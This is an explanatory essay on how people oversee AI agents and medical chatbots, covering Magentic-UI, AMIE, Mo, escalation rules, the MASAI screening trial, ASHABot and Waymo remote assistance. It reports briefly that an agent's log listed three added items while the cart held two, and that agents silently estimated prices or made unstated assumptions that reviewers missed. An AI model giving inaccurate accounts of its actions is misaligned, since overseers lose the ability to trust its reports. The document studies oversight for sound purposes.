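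For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents. The developers set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. Much of this work was preventive, whereas earlier research had mostly portrayed oversight as a reaction to what an agent had done. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer, separates previewing a plan from confirming a single step and from interrupting, pausing or taking over. A person who has only read the plan still has to follow the work to learn what the agent did.

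### How Magentic-UI shares a task

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft that combines all three arrangements. The prototype browses the web, writes and runs code, and handles files. One test task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

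The user types the task, and a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if it finds the request unclear. It then writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it, such as the one that browses or the one that writes code. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. In the aquarium task, she might add that the family lives in Washington State, which affects the ticket price. The agents don't start on the steps until she accepts the plan.

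During execution, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, it drafts another for the user to approve. The user can see the agent's browser, and she can pause the work, type a correction, or take over the browser and then hand it back. The software also treats her as a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign her a step that the other agents have failed to complete, such as a CAPTCHA.

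A separate check covers risky actions. Magentic-UI's developers labelled every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since it might open a menu or place an order, so another AI model decides whether to ask the user.

At the end, the user receives an answer and a record of the actions the system took to reach it. She can review the record or ask follow-up questions. If a question requires further action, the system starts a new round of planning.

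### Simulated helpers and real users

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a person's help adds to Magentic-UI's performance, using another language model to simulate the person. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web searches, files and code. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model. It answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user ran on the same model as Magentic-UI but had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a human. Magentic-UI requested help from this better-informed user in only 10% of tasks.

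Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That seems too generous, since a simulated user never gets bored or looks away, and few real users have a written solution to hand. In 18% of the tasks, the better-informed helper also supplied the final answer because Magentic-UI had given none, so some of the gain may have come from the helper answering the question itself. The tests date from spring 2025, and newer models would score much higher without help, so the current value of such help is uncertain.

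In the study with real people, 12 users took part for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: the aquarium calculation, a pizza order, and a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. Seven edited plans before execution to add their own preferences, and ten made changes while the agent was working, with mixed success. They generally found the system easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. Many would rather have left it running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

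### What people miss in an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often those tasks ended in a wrong result. Its first study evidently draws on the same sessions, since it has the same tasks and many of the same participant quotations. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10, and the aquarium calculation in 10 of 12. In total, 16 of 31 attempts failed, although users could edit the plan, watch the browser, take over and inspect the record.

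Most of the errors were small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI drew attention to it and the other because she happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

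A second study tested whether a shorter record would help. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a cited summary that linked statements to screenshots, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants also spent the longest on the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer.

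People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are perhaps more useful than the percentages. Many wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done it the same way. They had judged the approach but overlooked how the agent carried it out.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. They compared it with the ordinary Magentic-UI record in a controlled experiment with 12 new participants. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of each set were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

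Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference that could easily be chance. Counts reconstructed from the published averages suggest that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary record. They took an average of 230 seconds to find an error with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary record. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

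These participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, but they weren't experts in the subjects of the questions. The researchers prepared the new interface's annotations by hand, and software might annotate less well. Even so, people who knew their job was to check an answer, and spent about four minutes on it, missed nearly half of the errors.

### How much control people keep in ordinary use

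Outside experiments, people seem to stay quite involved in their conversations with chatbots. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI model classified each one by how much control the person had kept. It classified 72% as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18.2% as done by the AI alone or with minimal input. The AI worked this autonomously in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

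The medical figure is less reassuring than it looks. Under the definition the model received, a human "leads" when the AI needs human input to complete the task. A man who asks about his cough has to describe his symptoms, so his conversation could easily count as human-led even if he believes everything the AI tells him.

People did treat important work somewhat differently. The share who used an answer without changing it fell from 21% for the least critical tasks to 13% for the most critical. But fewer people reworked the answer for the most critical tasks (52%) than for the tier just below (60%), and more asked for explanations. People may find it harder to challenge the AI when the subject is difficult as well as important, though some may want to understand an answer before relying on it.

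None of this measures how well people detect errors, because nobody established which of the AI's answers were wrong. A transcript can look the same whether the person accepted a right answer or a wrong one. Shao and colleagues found some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an incorrect output, in about half of the conversations, but that count excludes errors that neither the user nor the classifier recognised. For privacy reasons, the researchers received only grouped results, so they couldn't check the classifications against the conversations. The data also leave out Anthropic's agentic products, where planning, watching and taking over matter most.

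Agents seem to get less attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring. Several people interviewed for the study skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up reading it because there was too much.

In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with AI on problems from their own jobs. The professionals used 65.9% of the AI outputs as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Many of these decisions happened outside the chat. One architect, for example, kept the zoning from an AI floor plan but rebuilt the walls in a design program to fix the circulation. A correction like this can draw on real expertise but never reach the agent. The recordings don't show whether the professionals were right to accept the outputs they left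 unchanged.

Hayati and colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with the collaboration in sessions where they and the agent worked in parallel more often. The relationship was weak, and harder tasks might explain it. But it raises a doubt about doing something else while the agent works, a plan popular among Magentic-UI's users.

### A physician on every call

In Brodeur and colleagues' Boston clinic study of AMIE, a physician watched each of the 100 chats from beginning to end. Seven board-certified internists shared the work, keeping their cameras and microphones off unless a chat met one of four stop criteria and they had to interrupt.

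None did, which left AMIE's ordinary mistakes to the debrief after each chat. Brodeur and colleagues list three times that supervisors commented during or after the chat, while Live Well News reported six. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Because the debrief was on the same call, the patient could hear a correction before acting on the error.

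It is tempting to read the absence of stops as evidence of good supervision. But the number of justified stops depends on two things:

**expected stops = chats × share that become dangerous × share of those that the supervisor recognises**

The supervisor will stop no chats if none becomes dangerous, or if some do and she misses them all, so zero stops in 100 chats gives no estimate of her detection rate. It doesn't even show that stops would be very rare in a larger group, since a true rate of 3% would still produce no stops in 100 chats about 5% of the time.

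The most likely explanation is that few or none of the chats were dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the chatbot or arguing with it. Other physicians later rated the quality of nearly all the conversations favourably, but they were not looking for moments when the supervisor should have intervened. The research team did review the transcripts of the first ten chats to check that the supervision was effective, and then continued without changing the protocol.

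Measuring how well supervisors detect danger would require some dangerous chats. Researchers could have actors play patients who mention a warning sign that the AI overlooks, and mix these sessions with ordinary ones without telling the supervisors. Independent physicians could also read every transcript and mark where they would have interrupted. The second method is easier to arrange but might require thousands of chats if real danger is rare.

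A physician who watches each patient's chat live can also work only as fast as the conversation. If a chat and debrief took 30 minutes, a supervisor could complete at most two cases an hour, however quickly the AI could respond to other patients. In Boston, each patient was due to see another clinician afterwards. The supervisors had to help some patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing, and older patients often needed longer chats.

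Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement is resource-intensive and suggest it as a gold standard for safety oversight. That is easy to justify for a first test on real patients, but a permanent service would probably need more physician time than ordinary care, unless the chat made the later appointment much shorter. A supervisor could watch several chats at once, but she might then miss one patient describing chest pain while she read another's medication list.

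### Fifteen minutes to review a message

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week test of Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, in an existing service where members chat with doctors. Mo answers the patient directly, and a general practitioner then has 15 minutes to rate each message on a four-level scale. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over, after which Mo can't resume. The doctor can also step in at any other time. When a conversation ends, the doctor reviews all of it and must personally check in with the patient.

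The doctors found no inaccuracies in 95% of the 298 completed conversations and flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. They rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid another three, which Lizée and colleagues report did no harm. Rating every message therefore produced 48 examples of unsatisfactory work, most of which would be missing from a record of emergency stops alone.

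The weakness of the design is that patients can read Mo's messages before a doctor has checked them. Alan tells its members that a doctor verifies every message within 15 minutes. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and a completed conversation had only about four Mo messages. At that pace, a patient could finish in five or six minutes, before the deadline for reviewing even the first message. Lizée and colleagues don't report how quickly the doctors reviewed messages, and many reviews may have been much faster than the limit.

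A 15-minute delay matters little for advice about a mild rash, and the doctor can correct what the patient has read at the final check-in. The delay could be dangerous if Mo told someone with a serious allergic reaction to wait. Alan reduced this risk by restricting what Mo could handle. During the study, Mo left 640 of 1,566 conversations to the human service because they concerned administrative questions or showed signs of mental distress.

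| | AMIE in Boston | Mo at Alan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | One physician per live chat | A doctor assigned to the conversation |
| When | As the messages appear | Within 15 minutes of each message |
| How she can intervene | Stop the chat, correct errors in a debrief | Rate or hide messages, take over, correct errors at a check-in |
| Recorded interventions | 0 stops, 3 remarks | 45 poor ratings, 3 hidden messages |
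| Detection rate | Unknown | Unknown |

A doctor supervising Mo doesn't have to watch continuously, so she can attend to other patients between messages. But she still reads everything, reviews each conversation at the end and writes to every patient. Lizée and colleagues don't report the physician time per case, so we can't tell how much of it Mo saved. No one independently checked the doctors' ratings either, so messages with errors the doctors missed would count as good.

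### Can a good plan replace watching?

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that when a person and an agent plan together, the person can monitor execution less closely. Even with a good plan, the person still needs to supervise the agent, because many errors don't arise until the work begins.

| Error | Can a reader see it in the plan? | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intends to use an unsuitable website | Yes | Before work starts |
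| The doctor's list of causes to rule out omits tuberculosis | Yes | Before work starts |
| Nobody has said whether the family lives in Washington State | Only if the reader knows that it affects the price | When the agent chooses a ticket |
| The agent can't find a child's price and estimates one | No | During the search |
| The agent uses a Monday price after the user asked for a weekend | No | When it selects a date |
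| The log lists three items but the cart holds two | No | After the agent acts |
| AMIE places a past operation in the future | No | During the chat |

A plan is also much shorter than the work it describes. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median Magentic-UI plan had two steps. A longer plan could include more choices, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many of the agent's assumptions arise at decision points that nobody can predict during planning. Asking the user about each one as it arises would bring back the constant interruptions that planning was meant to avoid.

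Planning may even make some later errors harder to notice, as it did for the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then helped carry it out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the experiment found that involving people in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but the problem lies at least partly in how people judge plans.

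Still, a plan can prevent errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to find one by one. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed intervened most often because an agent had misunderstood the task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Correcting a misunderstanding in the plan takes a sentence and may save hours of redoing work.

To replace checking, planning would have to prevent at least as many errors as a reviewer would catch. If an agent makes 100 errors and a reviewer who sees all the work catches 54% of them, the rate in the controlled experiment, 46 remain. Planning without later review would therefore have to prevent at least 54. If it prevented 40 and the reviewer then caught 54% of the other 60, about 28 would remain. No study has measured how many errors joint planning prevents, and 54% may be too high for daily use, where most answers are right and people check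 less carefully. But the two methods address partly different errors, so using both should usually beat relying on one.

Once the plan is set, how much supervision is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do before it delivers the result. A user can check a pizza order by looking at the cart before she pays, so watching every click would add little. A patient-facing chatbot can cause harm during the conversation, so reading the transcript afterward may be too late to prevent it.

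A plan can also make the later review easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to add and change requirements during planning, and an agent could then report on each requirement when it finished. If the doctor had agreed with the AI that it must ask the man with the cough about weight loss, she could look for his answer in the transcript and notice an omission that is otherwise easy to overlook.

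## Sending only some cases to an expert

With escalation, a doctor doesn't have to read every transcript or watch every chat. The AI completes most cases itself and passes the rest to her, and she usually has to work out the answers herself instead of judging ones the AI has proposed. Nobody approves the cases the AI keeps, so it matters a great deal which ones it sends.

A fixed rule is the simplest way to choose which cases go to an expert. A clinic might send every patient who has coughed up blood to a doctor, whatever else the patient tells the AI. This rule works even when the AI is wrongly confident that nothing is the matter. Alan's chatbot Mo did something similar when it left administrative questions and signs of mental distress to people. But fixed rules cover only the dangers somebody anticipated, and they send the doctor some harmless cases, such as a patient whose blood came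 from a nosebleed.

Other systems send a case to an expert when the AI is uncertain. The AI might rate bronchitis and asthma as about equally likely, find nothing relevant in its reference documents, or give a different answer from a second AI model working on the same case.

Predicted risk is a reason to escalate separate from uncertainty. If an AI puts a patient's chance of lung cancer at 95%, there isn't much uncertainty, but the patient clearly needs a doctor. If it can't tell which of two mild viruses a patient has, the uncertainty is high, but a doctor's opinion would change little because the advice is the same for both.

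### When a case is worth an expert's time

A decision rule can take both uncertainty and risk into account. Let p be the AI's chance of getting a case wrong, q the expert's chance of getting it wrong, L the cost of an error and k the cost of the expert's time. Leaving the case with the AI has an expected cost of p × L. Sending it costs q × L for the mistakes the expert will make, plus k for her time. So it pays to

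**send a case when p × L > q × L + k**

Suppose an error costs $1,000, the doctor gets 2% of cases wrong, and her time costs $20 per case. Sending her a case then costs $40 on average, $20 for her time and $20 for her errors. If the AI has a 5% chance of getting a case wrong, leaving it with the AI costs $50 on average, so the clinic should send it to the doctor. If the chance is 3%, leaving it with the AI costs $30, so the AI should keep it, even though the doctor would be less likely to make a mistake.

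The dividing line in this example is 4%. If an error cost $10,000, the line would fall to 2.2%, because the doctor's time would matter much less.

The doctor's own chance of error, q, is easy to forget. Cases that confuse an AI are often hard for doctors too. If the doctor would get 6% of them wrong, sending her one on which the AI has a 5% chance of error makes things worse even if her time is free. The AI also often has to estimate p, its own chance of error, and that estimate can be wrong. If it reports 3% for a group of cases but gets 10% of them wrong, the clinic will keep cases that cost it $100 each when sending them would have cost $40. k should also include any harm the patient suffers while he waits.

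Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to estimate p and q together by training a system on past cases that include both the expert's decisions and the right answers. The system can then learn where the expert is the better judge. With the costs above, the clinic should send a case when the AI's error rate exceeds the doctor's by more than two percentage points. Suppose the AI gets 6% of rashes and 3% of drug interactions wrong, while the doctor gets 7% and 0.5% wrong. A system that escalated by uncertainty alone would send the rashes first, although only the drug interactions justify the doctor's fee.

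Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that earlier work of this kind ignores how people's beliefs and effort change with the set of cases they receive. A doctor who knows that she gets only the doubtful cases may read more carefully, or she may start to suspect serious disease in all of them. Either way, the q from her old records is no longer correct.

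### Testing a threshold before relying on it

An organisation that sends uncertain cases to an expert has to decide how much uncertainty to accept without review. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) study a common arrangement in which one AI program writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the organisation releases the answer without human review. If not, the first program tries again, and after a set number of failed attempts the task goes to an expert.

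Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of tasks the AI completes. But Cho and Sun show that the error rate among the released answers can rise or fall, so an organisation can't use the scores alone to decide where to set the threshold.

One solution is to have experts judge a sample of the answers that each setting would release, and to accept a setting only if it produces so few errors that luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the organisation tolerates a 5% error rate and wants to be 95% sure of staying below it. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. A single setting would therefore need 59 answers with no errors, or a larger sample with a few errors. Comparing several settings takes more answers, because the chance that at least one passes by luck is higher.

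Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2% on average. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, which was within the 5% limit. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores, either exceeded that limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

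Experts would still have to answer three-quarters of the questions, so the saving is modest. It also depends on both AI programs staying the same and on new questions resembling those in the sample, so an organisation that upgrades its model would need to call the experts back and test again.

### The errors an expert never sees

In the earlier example, a doctor who reviewed all 1,000 drafts caught 6 of the 20 errors and left 14. Suppose the AI sends her only 100 cases, and she spends 10 minutes on each and catches 80% of the errors in them. The number of errors remaining then depends heavily on how many of the 20 are among her 100 cases.

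| Design | Coverage | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of all 1,000 drafts | 100% | 30% | 6 | 14 | 33 hours |
| 100 cases, well chosen | 70% | 80% | about 11 | about 9 | 17 hours |
| 100 cases, badly chosen | 20% | 80% | about 3 | about 17 | 17 hours |

With 70% coverage, the doctor leaves fewer errors than the approval gate did, in half the time, but with 20% coverage she leaves more. At 20%, 16 of the 17 remaining errors are in answers she never saw, so reading more carefully would hardly help. Escalation needs 37.5% coverage to match the gate, and a hundred cases chosen at random would give 10%. The hundred cases the AI sends because it doubts its answers must therefore contain nearly four times as many errors as a random hundred would.

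Errors that the AI makes with confidence escape expert review. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these errors in a system that helps medical experts write clinical guidelines. Two AI agents separately extract the data from each published study, and a third program compares the results and alerts an expert when they differ. Experts had to verify 22.7% of the extraction tasks, and the finished data were 98.0% accurate. All the remaining errors were missing numbers. The comparison flagged only mismatches, so no expert was alerted to look for a number that both agents had missed.

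The scheme still seems much better than having no checks, because a single agent working without experts extracted only 85.3% of the data correctly. That comparison removed both the second agent and the experts, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The experts also did well when the agents disagreed about whether to include a study. The result after expert review matched the original guideline for 21 of 22 articles.

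Lin and colleagues could count the missed numbers by checking against published guidelines, but a clinic has no such reference. If its AI escalates few cases, the AI may be making few errors or making them confidently. The clinic can't tell which without reviewing some of the cases the AI didn't escalate.

### One radiologist or two

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, tested sorting cases by predicted risk. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial used an AI risk score from 1 to 10 to decide which examinations needed both. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas,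 after first reading the image without them.

A safety analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how unevenly the cancers fell across the scores. These are the results for the women whose examinations the AI scored:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

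The second radiologist thus read about 7% of the examinations, which contained 85% of the cancers found. That figure leaves out cancers that were not found, so a harder test is interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI gave 87–90% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers. Some of those tumours were probably not visible on the earlier mammogram. Still, the AI seems to miss many of the cancers that radiologists also tend to miss, and those are the cases where a second reader would be most useful.

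The full trial included almost 106,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found in the AI group and 262 in the group with standard double reading. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692). Nobody measured the hours saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction among the first 80,000 women equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

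The interval cancers took another two years to appear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard-reading group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could easily be chance, and the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

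These are very good results for a design that removed nearly half of the expert work. The sorting saved the time, but it probably didn't find the extra cancers, since taking away a second reader can hardly improve detection. Those probably came from the marks and from radiologists' knowledge of the score. The radiologists also often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only about 39% of them.

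All the reading took place at one Swedish site with one AI product, and most of the radiologists were experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for tumours that would never have harmed them.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so it also stopped short of full escalation. If nobody had read the examinations scoring 1 to 7, the programme would have avoided another 30,000 readings and missed the six cancers in that group. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours on low-risk images for each cancer she finds there. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how she would otherwise use the time, and a screening programme short of radiologists might reasonably decide either way.

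### Dividing the cases or helping with each one

A system that sorts the cases could also show the expert the AI's assessment of those it sends her. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much that adds. Online participants with no special training judged whether statements were true or false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each was true.

Suppose the AI says there is a 95% chance that a statement is true, and that such estimates are accurate. Accepting the AI's verdict will then be right 95% of the time. If people who see the estimate are right only 90% of the time, asking them loses five points of accuracy. When the AI says 55%, its verdict is little better than a coin toss and a person will probably do better. A designer who knows how often people are right at each level of the AI's estimate can therefore work out which cases to automate. (The 90% is invented, but participants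 did make more mistakes than the AI when it was confident.)

Agarwal and colleagues measured people's accuracy in a first experiment, used it to predict how five designs would perform, and then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The most accurate design automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. But people did about as well on those cases without the estimate, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing the estimate helped noticeably only when people had to decide every case.

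The participants trusted the AI about as much as it deserved but trusted their own judgement too much, so they sometimes overruled the AI when it was confident and right. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident, though this did little harm.

Professionals may have the same difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors, which found that it would usually be best to assign a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. One reason was that the radiologists failed to allow for the overlap between what they knew and what the AI knew. If a doctor and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)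 shows mathematically that a person who allows correctly for the overlap always adds something to the AI, but that once the AI is good enough, a person who ignores the overlap makes the result worse than the AI's own answer.

A wider collection of experiments supports the same conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. That is a demanding comparison, since an organisation often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better. The finding doesn't conflict with the MASAI trial, which compared radiologists with and without AI help and had no group of women assessed by the AI alone.

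In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model at the time, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o. But it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone, and the estimate doesn't account for the time people spend. Escalation may therefore soon add little accuracy on this task. A physician is in a stronger position than an untrained fact-checker because she can learn things the AI doesn't know by listening to the patient's chest or ordering a test.

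### When the experts don't answer

Escalation also works only if someone is available to respond. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers have three to four weeks of initial training and visit families to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and childcare. They ask the chatbot questions on WhatsApp, and it answers from documents that doctors have vetted.

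If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot says it doesn't know and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers. It looks for an answer that at least three of them agree on. If their answers conflict, it uses the majority answer, and if there are too few replies or a tie, it asks more nurse-midwives. Ramjee and colleagues required this consensus because nurse-midwives have only 18 months of training.

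Over 107 days, 20 health workers asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot forwarded 264 of them to 15 nurse-midwives. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests to take a question, about 26 per forwarded question, and they accepted 1,491. They reached a consensus on 19 questions. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the health worker had usually found the answer another way.

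The nurse-midwives had good reasons for ignoring the prompts. They received no pay for the extra work, and some found the questions too basic. Others needed to know more before they could answer safely, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, but the system gave them no way to ask. Several also worried about being held to a wrong answer or exposed for not having one ("Everyone will know that I don't know the answer").

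The design treated k in the decision rule as zero, but the nurse-midwives disagreed. Paying one of them to be on call each day would probably have produced far more answers, though one opinion would be less reliable than three. The requirement for three was hard to meet anyway, since each question received an average of 2.3 replies.

The health workers lost less than it might seem from these numbers, because the chatbot answered 84% of their clinical questions by itself. But nurse-midwives never saw those answers. In a pilot before the launch, field staff checked the replies to 374 questions and marked 75 as "I don't know" and nine as inaccurate. Only the "I don't know" replies qualified for escalation. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, so the chatbot had no basis for treating those answers as uncertain.

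### Advice for driverless cars

A driverless taxi stuck at a junction can't wait 59 hours for help. When one of Waymo's cars meets something its software can't interpret, such as an unusual lane closure, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the car throughout and can reject the suggestion.

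In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one worker for roughly every 43 cars, whereas the Boston study of AMIE needed one physician for every chat. If each worker helps one car at a time, 70 workers are enough only if the average car needs help less than about 2.3% of the time.

Sending only some cases to an expert can fail when many cases need help at once. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. According to the company, the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. A clinic could have the same problem in a flu epidemic, when the AI would be unsure about many patients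 on the same day and the doctors would already be busy. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many experts such a system needs.

### Calling on a person for one thing

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents use people in general the way the car uses a remote worker, who answers one question so that it can drive on. An agent can already call on software tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, when a task requires them. Under the proposal, it would also have a profile of each available person and call on them when it needs something they can supply.

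The profile covers capabilities, information and authority. For the man with the cough, the AI might need a nurse to listen to his lungs, which is a capability. It might need to ask him whether he would accept a hospital stay, which is information. And it might need a doctor to prescribe an antibiotic, which requires authority. Only some of these requests depend on the AI being unsure of its answer, since it could be certain which antibiotic is right and still lack the authority to prescribe it.

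Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 people, half of whom planned trips and half of whom outlined stories. Each person did one task with an agent that managed the work and called on them, and a similar task with an ordinary assistant that they directed themselves. The travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent managed the work and 72.7% when the person did. Independent raters also preferred the stories written with the managing agent, and the writers found that the work took less effort. But some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance.

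This is only weak evidence about domain experts. The participants were users, and the agent mostly asked for their own preferences and ideas, which nobody else could correct. A doctor's answer can be wrong, so the agent needs some idea of how reliable she is on that kind of question. Tang and colleagues had participants rate themselves in a questionnaire, but a clinic would do better to use records of each doctor's past decisions. An agent that relies on self-ratings will send rash cases to a doctor who overrates her skill with them.

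## The expert decides first and the AI checks

An expert and an AI can swap the roles they have at an approval gate, so that the expert does the work and the AI checks it. A doctor examines the patient, makes the diagnosis and writes the plan, and the AI reads her notes and alerts her if it detects a likely mistake. If she has written "bronchitis" for the man with the cough, the AI might point out that a three-week cough with weight loss calls for a tuberculosis test. She can then order the test or dismiss the alert. By Baum and Laux's causal test, she is in the loop and the AI is on it, because care can go ahead without the AI but not without her.

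The errors to catch are now the expert's own. An alert corrects one only if the AI notices it and she then acts. An alert can also do harm, if it leads her to abandon a decision that was right. So

**errors removed = errors flagged and fixed − right decisions changed for the worse**

In a hypothetical example, a doctor makes decisions about 100 patients and gets 10 wrong. The AI flags 7 of the 10, and she fixes 5. It also flags 18 correct decisions, and she wrongly changes 2 of those. After reading 25 alerts, she has 7 errors instead of 10.

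A drawback of this design is that the expert still has to do all the work and also has to read the AI's alerts, whereas the AI in the MASAI trial reduced the workload. The design makes most sense where experts would see every patient anyway and the aim is to improve their decisions rather than make more of them.

### What going first protects against

The usual argument for having the expert decide first is that it limits anchoring, the tendency of an early number or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read background information before estimating quantities, and saw a high or low number either before or after reading it. The number had a weaker pull when people saw it after the information. Their estimates were then 68% as far from the number as the true value was, compared with 51% when they saw the number first.

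A physician who sees the AI's diagnosis as soon as she opens a case is in a similar position to those participants, although they weren't judging AI advice. The AI's suggestion may affect which symptoms she looks for in the transcript. If she writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, she has at least looked at the case once without that influence.

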